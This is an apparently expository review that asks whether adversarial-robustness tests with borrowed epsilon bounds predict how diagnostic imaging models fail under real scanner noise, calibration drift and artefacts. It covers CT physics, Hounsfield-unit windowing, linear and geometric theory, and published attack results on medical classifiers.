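# Adversarial perturbations and real image degradation in medical AI: do robustness tests match clinical failure?

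## How diagnostic images are made, how they degrade, and what an adversarial test does

A diagnostic image model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a medical image as an array of numbers and returns a finding, such as the probability of a haemorrhage on a CT slice of the head or the most likely diagnosis for a mole in a photograph. Someone who can inspect the network's calculations can make its answer wrong by changing the image's pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. To test robustness, they perturb a set of images within a fixed limit and report the share that the model still classifies correctly. Hospitals need models that are robust to more ordinary variation, which arises because patients breathe, X-ray tubes age and vendors update software, and which nobody designs to fool a model.

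### From the detector to the model

In computed tomography (CT), an X-ray source and a row of detectors circle the patient, and the detectors count the photons that get through at each angle. If the source sends λ₀ photons along a line, the expected number arriving is λ₀·exp(−p), where p is the total attenuation along that line. The actual count varies around this value. *Learned Shrinkage Approach for Low-Dose Reconstruction in Computed Tomography* models it as a Poisson variable, which describes the random arrival of photons, plus Gaussian noise. The Poisson variation is called quantum noise. Its typical size is the square root of the count, so the error is about 1% for a ray that delivers 10,000 photons and 10% for one that delivers 100. Low doses and large patients produce grainy images because fewer photons reach the detectors.

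A computer then reconstructs a slice from the counts, usually by filtered back projection, which smears each filtered measurement back along the line it came from. The department chooses a reconstruction kernel, a filter that sets the image's sharpness, edge enhancement and noise texture, as the European guideline *FDG PET/CT* explains. One scan can therefore yield both a smooth image and a sharp one.

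Simple reconstruction assumes that the patient lies still, the detectors respond alike and the beam has a single energy. When one of these assumptions fails, the image shows a characteristic artefact, which can imitate or hide disease. A faulty detector element produces a ring, and movement blurs or doubles edges. *State-of-the-Art Imaging Techniques in Metastatic Spinal Cord Compression* describes two ways in which metal degrades the image. An implant absorbs so many photons that few reach the detector (photon starvation), and it removes low-energy photons first, which raises the average energy of the remaining beam (beam hardening). These effects cause streaks, some of them dark bands in which the measured values are too low.

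The reconstructed attenuation μ becomes a Hounsfield unit (HU) by comparison with water:

$$\mathrm{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}}}$$

Water is 0 Hounsfield units (HU) and air is −1000. A miscalibrated scanner produces systematically wrong values, such as 6 HU for water, while the image looks normal. The file stores each value as a positive integer, with a slope and an intercept for converting it back to HU. Software that misreads the slope or intercept puts the whole scan on the wrong scale.

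CT files usually store each value in 12 bits, which allows 4,096 levels. Screens and many models take only 256, so someone has to choose a window, the range of Hounsfield units (HU) to spread over those 256 levels. Values below the window turn black, and values above it turn white. The toolbox in *RadAgent* (2026), a system that interprets chest CT step by step, has a preset window for the mediastinum (the middle of the chest) that is centred on 50 HU with a width of 350, so it covers −125 to 225. The choice of window can determine whether a finding is visible. In one neck scan in *A review of visualization techniques of post-mortem computed tomography data*, the material blocking the airway is visible in the lung window but not in the other three.

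Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the remaining steps for a current open model. Each slice becomes an ordinary colour image in which the red channel covers −1024 to 1024 HU for general anatomy, green covers −135 to 215 for soft tissue, and blue covers 0 to 80 for the brain. The software resizes each slice to 896 × 896 pixels, and the earlier *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives the final numerical scale as −1 to 1. A lung voxel at −800 HU therefore becomes roughly −0.78 in red and −1, the minimum, in the other two channels. Brain tissue at 40 HU is near the middle of all three. A calibration error of 6 HU would move that brain voxel by 0.3% of the red range and 7.5% of the blue. Interpolation during resampling also smooths fine texture. If a study has more than 85 slices, MedGemma 1.5 uses an evenly spaced selection, which can miss a small lesion that lies between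 the selected slices.

A chest radiograph needs no reconstruction, because the detector records a single projection. The manufacturer's software adjusts contrast, suppresses noise and sharpens edges before the hospital stores the file, and this processing differs between vendors. Dataset builders then add their own processing. The pipeline in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) scales the image to 8 bits, equalises its histogram (reassigning grey levels so that all 256 occur about equally often) and saves a JPEG at quality 95. The conversion code in *CheXpert Plus* (2024) is similar but also inverts any image whose header marks it as a negative. Equalisation makes each pixel's final value depend on all the others, so a metal marker or a wide black border can change the grey level of lung elsewhere in the image. JPEG compression discards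 fine detail and can leave faint square blocks.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) has no equivalent of the Hounsfield scale. Its brightness values depend on the scan sequence, the receiver coils and the scanner's gain, and they are meaningful only relative to one another. MedGemma 1.5 rescales each volume's brightness values between their own minimum and maximum, so one very bright voxel darkens everything else. Uneven magnetic fields and coil sensitivity also add smooth shading to the image, called the bias field, and the model's published preprocessing has no step to remove it. When patients move, ghost copies of their anatomy appear across the image.

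Of the four image types, skin photographs are the least closely tied to physical measurements. The camera's software balances the colours, sharpens the edges and compresses the file, usually without recording these changes, and the lighting, distance and angle depend on who takes the picture. A dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own lamp that the clinician places on the skin, removes some of this variation.

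### Noise, artefacts and shifts

The grain in a low-dose CT scan is random noise. It would differ pixel by pixel if the scan were repeated a minute later, and averaging many scans would remove it. The dark band beside a hip implant is a structured artefact, which averaging would not remove because it would appear in much the same place on every repeat.

Both are faults of a single image, whereas a shift is a difference between collections of images. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) distinguish the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, from the image that the equipment makes of it. Acquisition shift changes how the same anatomy turns into an image, while population shift changes the anatomy being imaged. Both occur in their example of a team that trains a brain tumour model on research scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine, mostly of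 older patients, and then deploys it on conventional 1.5-tesla machines. The weaker magnet is an acquisition shift. The difference in ages, which brings different brain sizes and different tumours, is a population shift. *RadEdit* (2023) counts changes in scanner software as well as hardware as acquisition shift, so upgrading the software on an old machine can cause one.

Data cleaning can also create a shift. If a curator removes noisy or artefact-ridden scans, the training set no longer resembles the scans the clinic produces. Castro and colleagues liken this mismatch to acquisition shift.

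In practice, the two kinds of shift tend to occur together. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compared dermatology images from US clinics with images from Australia and New Zealand, where the technology, demographics, disease rates and season were all different. The cause of a fall in accuracy between two such sites is not clear from the fall itself, and may not be clear from the model's outputs either. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) varied the mix of scanners in a mammography test set. With 250 examinations, a statistical check on the model's outputs detected 25% of these acquisition shifts, while checks on features extracted from the images by trained networks detected at least 80%. Identifying the cause matters because recalibrating outputs for a change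 in disease frequency can make matters worse when the real cause is a new scanner.

### The adversarial test

An attack turns image change into an optimisation problem. Let x be the image, y its correct label, f the model and δ the change. The loss L is the number that training pushes down; it grows as the model's answer moves away from y. The attacker looks for the change that pushes it up the most:

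$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The expression under "max" is the L-infinity bound, which limits the change to any single pixel to ε (epsilon). At ε = 4/255, any number of pixels may change, in any pattern, and each may become lighter or darker by up to four grey levels on the 8-bit scale.

In security work, a threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Robustness benchmarks use a narrower definition. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the benchmark that did most to standardise the field, defines the threat model as the set of allowed perturbations and assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model's internals. (A black-box attacker lacks that access.) *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) had already objected that these rules have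 a weaker security rationale than other rules researchers could study.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest way to attack the problem. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image indicates, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The gradient-sign attack moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction, all at once:

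$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

This costs a single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses. It is also crude, because the gradient at the starting image is a poor guide once the image has moved. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point within the bound and made the procedure, projected gradient descent, the field's standard:

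$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π limits each pixel's change from its original value to at most ε.

Attacks that take more steps can reduce accuracy further. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a network learns from images perturbed during training to fool it. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean test images, 56.1% under the gradient-sign attack, 50.0% under seven projected steps and 45.8% under twenty, with the same ε for every attack. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore only an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it. For this reason, Croce and colleagues run four attacks in sequence, one of them black-box.

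### Where 4/255 and 8/255 come from

Goodfellow and colleagues gave reasons for the first values of ε. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of its range, so they argued that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. In their best-known demonstration, ε was equivalent to the smallest bit of the image encoding. For handwritten digits they allowed 0.25 of the full range, because these pixels are essentially either ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits.

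Researchers then began to choose ε by how visible the change was rather than by sensor precision. Kurakin and colleagues attacked 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, with ε from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 scale. In later experiments they kept ε to 16 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Mądry and colleagues used 8 for CIFAR-10 without explaining why. RobustBench then fixed ε at 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet, citing thresholds established in the literature, which researchers had chosen so that an image's true label should stay the same.

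That last condition is doubtful even for CIFAR-10's pictures of frogs and trucks. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) treats 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible. But in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked images that had fooled their most robust network, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. The study was small, and attacks on robust networks are the most likely to fool people too. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) called 8/255 unrealistically strong because simple detectors caught nearly every image attacked at that strength.

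Medical researchers adopted the existing perturbation limits unchanged. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, stress that medical images have distinct intensity distributions and need tailored methods, but their benchmark follows RobustBench's setting and uses perturbations of up to 8/255 on retinal photographs, skin images and chest X-rays. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, use 4/255 as a common value for image data and cite RobustBench for it. These limits were not derived from the drift of a CT scanner between calibrations, or from the few Hounsfield units that can separate a subtle lesion from healthy tissue.

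A borrowed ε could still be useful, because an attack might expose a general fragility that noise, implants and new scanners would also bring out. But it might equally expose a weakness that no scanner ever triggers. Mouton and colleagues note that image features that break under tiny adversarial changes need not be brittle under other shifts.

An evaluator can measure which clinical failures a model's accuracy under attack predicts. The evaluator would rank a group of diagnostic models with similar accuracy on clean images by their accuracy under attack at a stated ε, then rank them again by how much accuracy they lose under each of several clinical changes, such as a lower dose, a patient's metal hip, a new scanner or a different camera. The rankings may agree for some of these changes and differ for others.

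## What theory says about the size and direction of image changes

Two image changes of equal size can have very different effects on a model's answer because the effect also depends on direction, meaning which pixels get brighter, which get darker, and how closely that pattern matches the one the model relies on. An attacker computes a pattern that matches closely, while detector noise matches only by chance.

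### A model that adds up pixels

Suppose a model multiplies each of an image's d pixels by a fixed weight, adds up the results and reports an abnormality if the total is above zero:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i + b$$

A change δ moves this score by w·δ. An attacker who wants to lower the score, and who may change each pixel by at most ε, darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full ε. All the pixels then push the score the same way, and it moves by

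$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1$$

The sum of the absolute weights is their L1 norm. The gradient-sign attack is exact for a linear model, because no other change within the bound moves the score further. For a neural network it is only approximate. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

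Noise has a much weaker effect. If each pixel receives an independent random error with standard deviation σ, some errors raise the score and others lower it, and most of the movement cancels. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the score's movement is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i^2} = \sigma \|w\|_2$$

where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 norm, the ordinary length of the weight vector. Setting the two movements equal gives the amount of noise whose typical effect matches that of the attack:

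$$\sigma_{\text{equivalent}} = \varepsilon \, \frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}$$

The ratio of the weights' L1 norm to their L2 norm depends on how the weights are spread across pixels. If only one pixel has a nonzero weight, the ratio is 1 and the attacker gains nothing over noise. If all d pixels have weights of equal size, the ratio is √d. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation s, their average absolute value is s√(2/π). The L1 norm is then about d·s·√(2/π) and the L2 norm about s√d, so the ratio is about √(2d/π).

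A grey image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for neural networks, has d = 50,176, which gives a ratio of 179. An attack that changes each pixel by 1/255 therefore moves the score as far as noise with a standard deviation of 179/255, or 70% of the full range from black to white, which would hide the anatomy. If the attack changes each pixel by 4/255, the equivalent noise would have a standard deviation of 2.8 times the full range, which is impossible within the limits of pixel values.

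The attack's effect comes almost entirely from its direction rather than its size. Random errors spread evenly between −1/255 and +1/255 stay within the same bound, but their typical effect on this model is about 310 times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar gap when they trained networks on handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Training on random changes of the same maximum size left the figure at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while adversarial training cut it to 17.9%. Random changes almost never line up with the attack's direction, so training on them does little to help the network resist it.

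### Whether networks behave the same way

A neural network is nonlinear, but it can be nearly linear close to a given image. Its decision boundary is the set of images at which its answer changes. If that boundary is roughly flat near the image, the same arithmetic applies, with the network's gradient in place of the weights.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, proved this for boundaries that fit between two parallel planes. For random noise within an L-infinity bound, the noise a model tolerates divided by the attack it tolerates equals the L1 norm divided by the L2 norm, up to constants that depend on the acceptable error rate. They tested the prediction on VGG-19, a standard image network, by finding the noise level at which 1.5% of a photograph's noisy copies changed class. The prediction was close across 200 photographs.

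They also applied it to rounding, which reduces the number of grey levels in an image and shifts each pixel by an amount that behaves much like random noise. Most of the 8,000 photographs in their experiment kept their label at around 3 bits, or eight levels, even though the damage was obvious to the eye. Eight evenly spaced levels would lie about 36 apart on the 0–255 scale, so rounding could move a pixel by up to 18. A network can still classify an image correctly after changes of that size, yet misclassify it when an attacker moves each pixel by 1.

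Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already made the comparison using L2 length instead of the largest pixel change. A change in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest change that reaches the boundary. For the colour photographs in their experiments, that factor was about 400. If the attacker can only combine m randomly chosen patterns, the shortest successful change is √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted one. When m is 1% of d, it is only ten times as long. Across four networks, the average measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one.

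The dependence on d matters for medical images, which tend to be large. Goodfellow and colleagues' sum grows in proportion to the number of pixels if the average weight stays the same, but networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights, which slows the growth. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the L1 norm of the gradient grows as √d whatever the network's layout. A single grey channel at MedGemma's 896 × 896 resolution would have a ratio of about 715 under the bell-curve assumption, four times the figure for a 224 × 224 image. Training changes the weights, so a trained model's ratio has to be measured.

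### From errors in noise to nearby attacks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the best theoretical reason to expect that models which fail under attack will also fail under noise, and vice versa. The arithmetic above makes attacks and noise look unrelated, but Ford and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same geometry.

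Take a clean image that the model classifies correctly, make many copies with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and let r be the share the model gets wrong. For a linear model, the errors occupy everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Only one component of the noise matters, the part perpendicular to that boundary, and its standard deviation is σ however many pixels the image has. If D is the L2 distance to the boundary, a noisy copy crosses it with probability r = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard normal distribution. Solving for D gives

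$$D = -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(r)$$

In their worked example, the model gets 1% of copies wrong at σ = 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The inverse normal CDF of 0.01 is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the clean image. The typical length of the noise is σ√d, which is 5.54 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). A typical noisy copy is therefore 24 times as far from the clean image as the nearest error is. With only three values per image, the noise would have a typical length of about 0.17, shorter than the distance to the nearest error, and the attack would not be surprising.

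These are L2 distances. For a linear model with normally distributed weights, dividing them by √(2d/π), which is 44 for CIFAR-10, converts them to L-infinity bounds. A distance of 0.23 becomes an ε of about 1.3/255, so a linear model that misclassifies 1% of very noisy images will also fail when an attacker shifts each pixel value by just over one intensity level.

A real network's boundary can curve, which might seem to offer a way out. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how much curvature can help. Let E be the set of all images the model gets wrong, and suppose that a share r, less than half, of the noisy copies fall in it. For any distance t,

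$$P\big(\text{distance}(x, E) \le t\big) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(r) + \frac{t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where x is a random noisy copy. Setting the right-hand side to one half shows that the median noisy copy lies within −σΦ⁻¹(r) of an error, the same expression as before. Flat boundaries achieve equality. Any other shape with the same error rate leaves the typical noisy copy at least as close to a mistake. In the worked example, half of the noisy copies would lie within 0.23 of an error for any model at all.

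The theorem holds for any network, but it applies to noisy images and does not establish how far a clean image is from its nearest error. Ford and colleagues estimated that distance experimentally. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors for each test image and searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors farther away than its performance in noise would suggest. Around noisy images, all five networks they checked were already close to the theoretical limit, so making them much harder to attack there would have required reducing their errors in noise.

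Individual images match the prediction less closely. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies were classified as a miniature poodle, which gives a predicted distance of 0.246 to the nearest "poodle" error. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, and an attack free to choose any wrong class found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

One adversarially trained network for handwritten digits was a clear exception. It resisted small changes but was only 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise, against 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. When random pixels turned black, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to treat each pixel as either ink or blank paper, which removes small changes but not large ones. A network can therefore score well within one ε by using a method that fails on larger changes.

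Even where the linear approximation holds, errors in noise imply that a successful attack lies close by, but a nearby attack does not imply that noise will cause observable errors. For example, independent CT noise of 15 HU in a window 400 HU wide has a standard deviation of 0.0375 on a 0–1 pixel scale. If an attack at 1/255 just reaches the boundary of a linear model on a 224 × 224 image, the boundary is at an L2 distance of 0.70, or nearly 19 standard deviations of that noise. The chance that the noise causes an error is below one in 10⁷⁷, so testing with noise would almost certainly not reveal the model's vulnerability to the attack.

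### Why structured changes escape the argument

White noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel and equally strong in all of them, has no preferred direction. That is why a single number, the distance to the boundary, is enough to predict the error rate. For a change with a pattern, the angle matters as well. A change of length L crosses a flat boundary if

$$L \cos\theta > D$$

where θ is the angle between the change and the shortest route to the boundary. On a 224 × 224 image, the cosine for white noise is typically about 1/224. For an L-infinity attack on a model with bell-curve weights it is 0.80. For a miscalibrated scanner it could be anything, and neither D nor the error rate in noise contains any information about it.

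If a scanner adds the same amount c to every pixel, the score changes by c times the sum of the weights. In a model that responds to differences between neighbouring pixels, positive and negative weights cancel, so this offset has no effect. In a model that measures the average density of an organ, the weights over that organ all have the same sign, so the offset is the worst change an attacker could make within ε = c. The two models could still have the same distance to the decision boundary and the same error rates in noise.

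An offset is also far more likely than noise to align with a model's weights closely enough to match the attack. In a 400 HU window, adding 5 HU to every pixel of a 224 × 224 image is a change of length 2.8, which needs a cosine of only 0.25 with the weights to match the attack at 1/255. Even that would be very unlikely if the weights were random, because random directions in so large a space are almost perpendicular. But training fits the weights to anatomy, which is largely made of smooth regions, and offsets and shading are smooth too.

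The noise in a CT image also has some structure, because the reconstruction kernel spreads each error over neighbouring pixels. Franceschi and colleagues derived the corresponding result for correlated noise, in which the strength of the noise along the direction of the weights replaces its overall strength. Suppose the errors in each block of 8 × 8 pixels rise and fall together. The noise then moves the score eight times as far as white noise with the same standard deviation if the weights are roughly constant across a block, but hardly moves it if they alternate from pixel to pixel. White noise added by software can therefore be a poor substitute for real scanner noise.

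Ford and colleagues' tests show that adversarial training does not protect against every image change. They compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on a benchmark of simulated corruptions. Adversarial training raised accuracy under shot noise (the simulated version of photon noise) from 59.3% to 82.8%, and under a blur like that of frosted glass from 51.1% to 80.2%. But it lowered accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%, and under the heaviest fog from 76.6% to 44.2%. Contrast loss and fog are smooth changes that affect the whole picture, much like the changes caused by a different window setting or more scatter in an X-ray exposure.

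A second result shows that a structured image change may cause failure even when it is barely visible. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on photographs with severe noise, but 10% accurate on JPEG versions of the same noisy photographs, which look almost identical to people. The compression was not designed to fool the network. Medical datasets stored as JPEGs contain the same type of artefact, but their images are much cleaner, so the effect may be far smaller.

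### Epsilon in Hounsfield units

This theory applies to a particular scanner fault only if the fault fits within the bound. On CT, if the model's input covers a window of width W, a change of ε corresponds to ε × W Hounsfield units for any pixel that the window does not clip.

| Window | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | A 5 HU offset equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 80 HU wide | 0.3 HU | 1.3 HU | 2.5 HU | 15.9/255 |
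| Soft tissue, 400 HU wide | 1.6 HU | 6.3 HU | 12.5 HU | 3.2/255 |
| Lung, 1,500 HU wide | 5.9 HU | 23.5 HU | 47 HU | 0.9/255 |
| Very wide, 2,048 HU | 8.0 HU | 32 HU | 64 HU | 0.6/255 |

The same ε is thus about 25 times larger in physical terms in the widest window than in the narrowest. If a paper reports robustness at 8/255 on CT without giving the window, readers cannot tell whether the test covered changes of 2.5 HU or 64 HU. This conversion is not possible for stored radiographs and skin photographs, because their brightness values no longer have a fixed physical unit.

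Published tolerances show how much drift counts as normal. Under the American College of Radiology's *CT Quality Control Manual* (Dillon, Breeden and colleagues, 2017), technologists at accredited sites scan a container of water every day. The water's average CT number is typically within 3 HU of zero and must be within 5 HU, unless the manufacturer specifies otherwise. In Australia, the NSW Environment Protection Authority's *Radiation Standard 6* (2024) sets the same 5 HU limit and also requires the centre and edge of a water image to agree within 4 HU.

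The limits for accreditation are looser. The American College of Radiology's *Phantom Testing* page, revised in 2022, lists acceptable ranges for a standard test object of −7 to +7 HU for water, 110 to 135 HU for acrylic, and 850 to 970 HU for a bone-like material. Two scanners could both pass and differ by 25 HU on the acrylic, which is 16/255 in a soft-tissue window.

These limits apply to plastic and water, and patients may differ. The American College of Radiology's page *The 2017 CT QC Manual* explains that corrections for beam hardening and scatter can behave differently in a test object than in a person, and that beam energy varies between scanner models, so it advises that consistency over time may matter more than absolute limits. Similarly, if a model's training scans came from a scanner that has read 4 HU for water since installation, that offset is no problem, but a repair that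 returns the reading to zero would shift the model's inputs.

### Which clinical changes fit within the bound

The next table lists some ordinary changes in a soft-tissue window from −160 to 240 HU. The largest change to any one pixel determines whether an image is within the limit, because a single pixel over the limit puts the whole image outside it.

| Change | Largest pixel change | In 255ths | Within 4/255? | Within 8/255? |
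|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint ring artefact of 3 HU | 3 HU | 1.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Shading of 4 HU from centre to edge | 4 HU | 2.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration offset of 5 HU | 5 HU | 3.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Move between scanners that read −5 and +5 HU for water | 10 HU | 6.4 | No | Yes |
| Window centre moved by 20 HU | 20 HU | 12.8 | No | No |
| Contrast lowered by 20% around mid-grey | 40 HU | 25.5 | No | No |
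| White noise with a standard deviation of 15 HU | About 70 HU | About 45 | No | No |
| One-pixel shift where soft tissue meets lung | 200 HU | 127.5 | No | No |

The changes that fit within the bound are the small faults that quality control exists to catch. Dillon and colleagues suggest that a hospital might start calling for service when a ring reaches about 3 HU. Such faults soon exceed the bound when they combine. An offset of 5 HU plus 4 HU of shading reaches 5.7/255. In the 80 HU brain window, every fault in the table would exceed 8/255, since even 3 HU is 9.6/255.

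Noise with a standard deviation of 15 HU would exceed adversarial perturbation limits across much of a CT slice, moving about two-thirds of the pixels by more than 4/255 and 40% by more than 8/255. The largest error would be roughly 70 HU, because a 512 × 512 slice has 262,144 pixels, and the largest of that many independent normal errors is usually between 4.5 and 5 standard deviations from zero. Keeping the whole slice within 8/255 would require a standard deviation below about 2.7 HU.

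Routine scans are much noisier than that. The eCQI Resource Center's *Excessive Radiation Dose or Inadequate Image Quality for Diagnostic Computed Tomography* describes a US hospital quality measure that sets upper limits on noise for each type of examination, including 29 HU for a routine scan of the abdomen and pelvis, 49 HU for a routine chest scan and 55 HU for a low-dose chest scan. White noise of 49 HU would produce errors of about 230 HU somewhere in the slice, or 39/255 even in the wide lung window. Two scans of the same motionless patient, taken a minute apart on the same machine, would normally differ by more than the bound.

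The one-pixel shift is the most extreme entry and clinically the most trivial. In this window, soft tissue at 40 HU is mid-grey and lung at −800 HU is black, so a pixel that goes from one to the other changes in brightness by half of the full range. A radiologist would not notice the shift, and a useful model has to handle far larger ones because every patient lies in a slightly different position. The L-infinity bound is a poor measure of movement because it measures brightness at fixed positions.

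### What a pass or a failure implies

If a model is proved to give the same answer for every change within ε of an image, the proof covers every ring, offset and gentle shading within that limit, and every combination that stays within it, including those nobody has thought of. Testing a finite set of simulated faults can't guarantee this. Surviving an attack doesn't prove it either, and proofs are hard to obtain. Ford and colleagues point out that determining exactly whether such a change can alter the model's answer is NP-hard for every image, meaning that no known method is efficient in all cases.

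Geometry does not rule out such robustness, despite some discouraging theorems. On a high-dimensional sphere, most points lie close to an error even when errors are rare, which might suggest that any imperfect model is easy to attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents this as a warning that probably does not explain real adversarial examples by itself, since real images may have much more structure than points on a sphere. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved a more hopeful result for two-class problems. If the model is flexible enough, requiring robustness within ε moves its decision boundary away from the ideal one by at most order √ε, or order ε when the ideal boundary is smooth enough. Their result holds for any norm, but it does not guarantee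 that ordinary training will find such a model.

A failure under attack shows only that at least one harmful change exists within the bound. Such changes may be extremely rare. Suppose the earlier linear model on a 224 × 224 image has a boundary so close that the attacker needs only half of the permitted ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sums of independent random values, the chance that a random change from within the bound causes an error is below one in 10¹⁷⁰⁰. Random sampling would almost certainly miss this weakness, even though the attack succeeds every time.

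*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) relaxes the worst-case requirement by developing probabilistic robustness, which requires a model to be right for all but a small share of the changes within the bound. Worst-case robustness can reduce accuracy on clean images and require arbitrarily large amounts of training data. For some classes of problem, the relaxed version needs no more data than ordinary learning and loses almost no accuracy. It may suit a hospital worried about accidents better than one worried about attackers. However, it still needs a realistic distribution of changes, and independent random noise in each pixel does not represent the changes caused by a drifting scanner.

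A clinical fault such as the 5 HU offset is one of countless changes within the bound. A model that fails under attack at 4/255 may still handle that offset, and adding 5 HU to the test images would show within minutes whether it does.

Neither a proof of robustness within the bound nor a failure there is enough by itself to show how a model will handle changes outside it. For white noise, the linear picture supports a prediction. If a nearly linear model withstands every change within 1/255, its boundary should be far enough away to make errors from 15 HU of white noise extremely rare, even though that noise is many times larger than the bound. No comparable prediction exists for a change of window, a loss of contrast or a patient who has moved, because their effects depend on angles that the attack doesn't measure.

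## Attack experiments on diagnostic models

Researchers with full access to an ordinary diagnostic network have often driven its accuracy to zero with image changes too small to see. Results vary much more when the attacker has to develop the attack on a substitute network.

### Near-total failure with full access

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues set the pattern for later work in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2019). They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays, and melanoma in dermoscopy images. They then attacked these models with 20 steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 0.02. That is about 5/255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1, but 2.6/255 if it runs from −1 to 1, which is also common.

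| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Dermoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| White-box attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Black-box attack | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| White-box adversarial patch | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

For the black-box attack, the team computed each perturbation on a separately trained network with the same architecture, then tested the altered image on the target model. The adversarial patches are plainly visible, but a single optimised patch works on any image. As a control, they pasted in patches from ordinary images that the model had assigned most confidently to the wrong class.

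A foreign object in an image can seriously impair a model's performance even if nobody has optimised the object's pixels. With the ordinary patch, the area under the curve (AUC) for chest X-rays fell from 0.937 to 0.539. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy was still 92.1%, probably because most of the X-rays showed no pneumothorax.

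In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) tested how small the changes could be, using the same three tasks and architecture. At ε = 1/255, projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 0% for retinal photographs and chest X-rays and to 0.4% for dermoscopy. The weaker one-step gradient-sign attack left dermoscopy at 30%. On chest X-rays, even 0.3/255 cut accuracy from 94% to 0.6%.

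A change of 0.3/255 is less than half a grey level, so saving the attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round the change away. The attack alters the values that enter the network, so someone who could change only stored 8-bit images could not use it.

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, for which they cite perturbations above 8/255. The comparison is uneven because the 8/255 figure comes from targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong answer, while in their medical tests they counted any wrong answer as a success.

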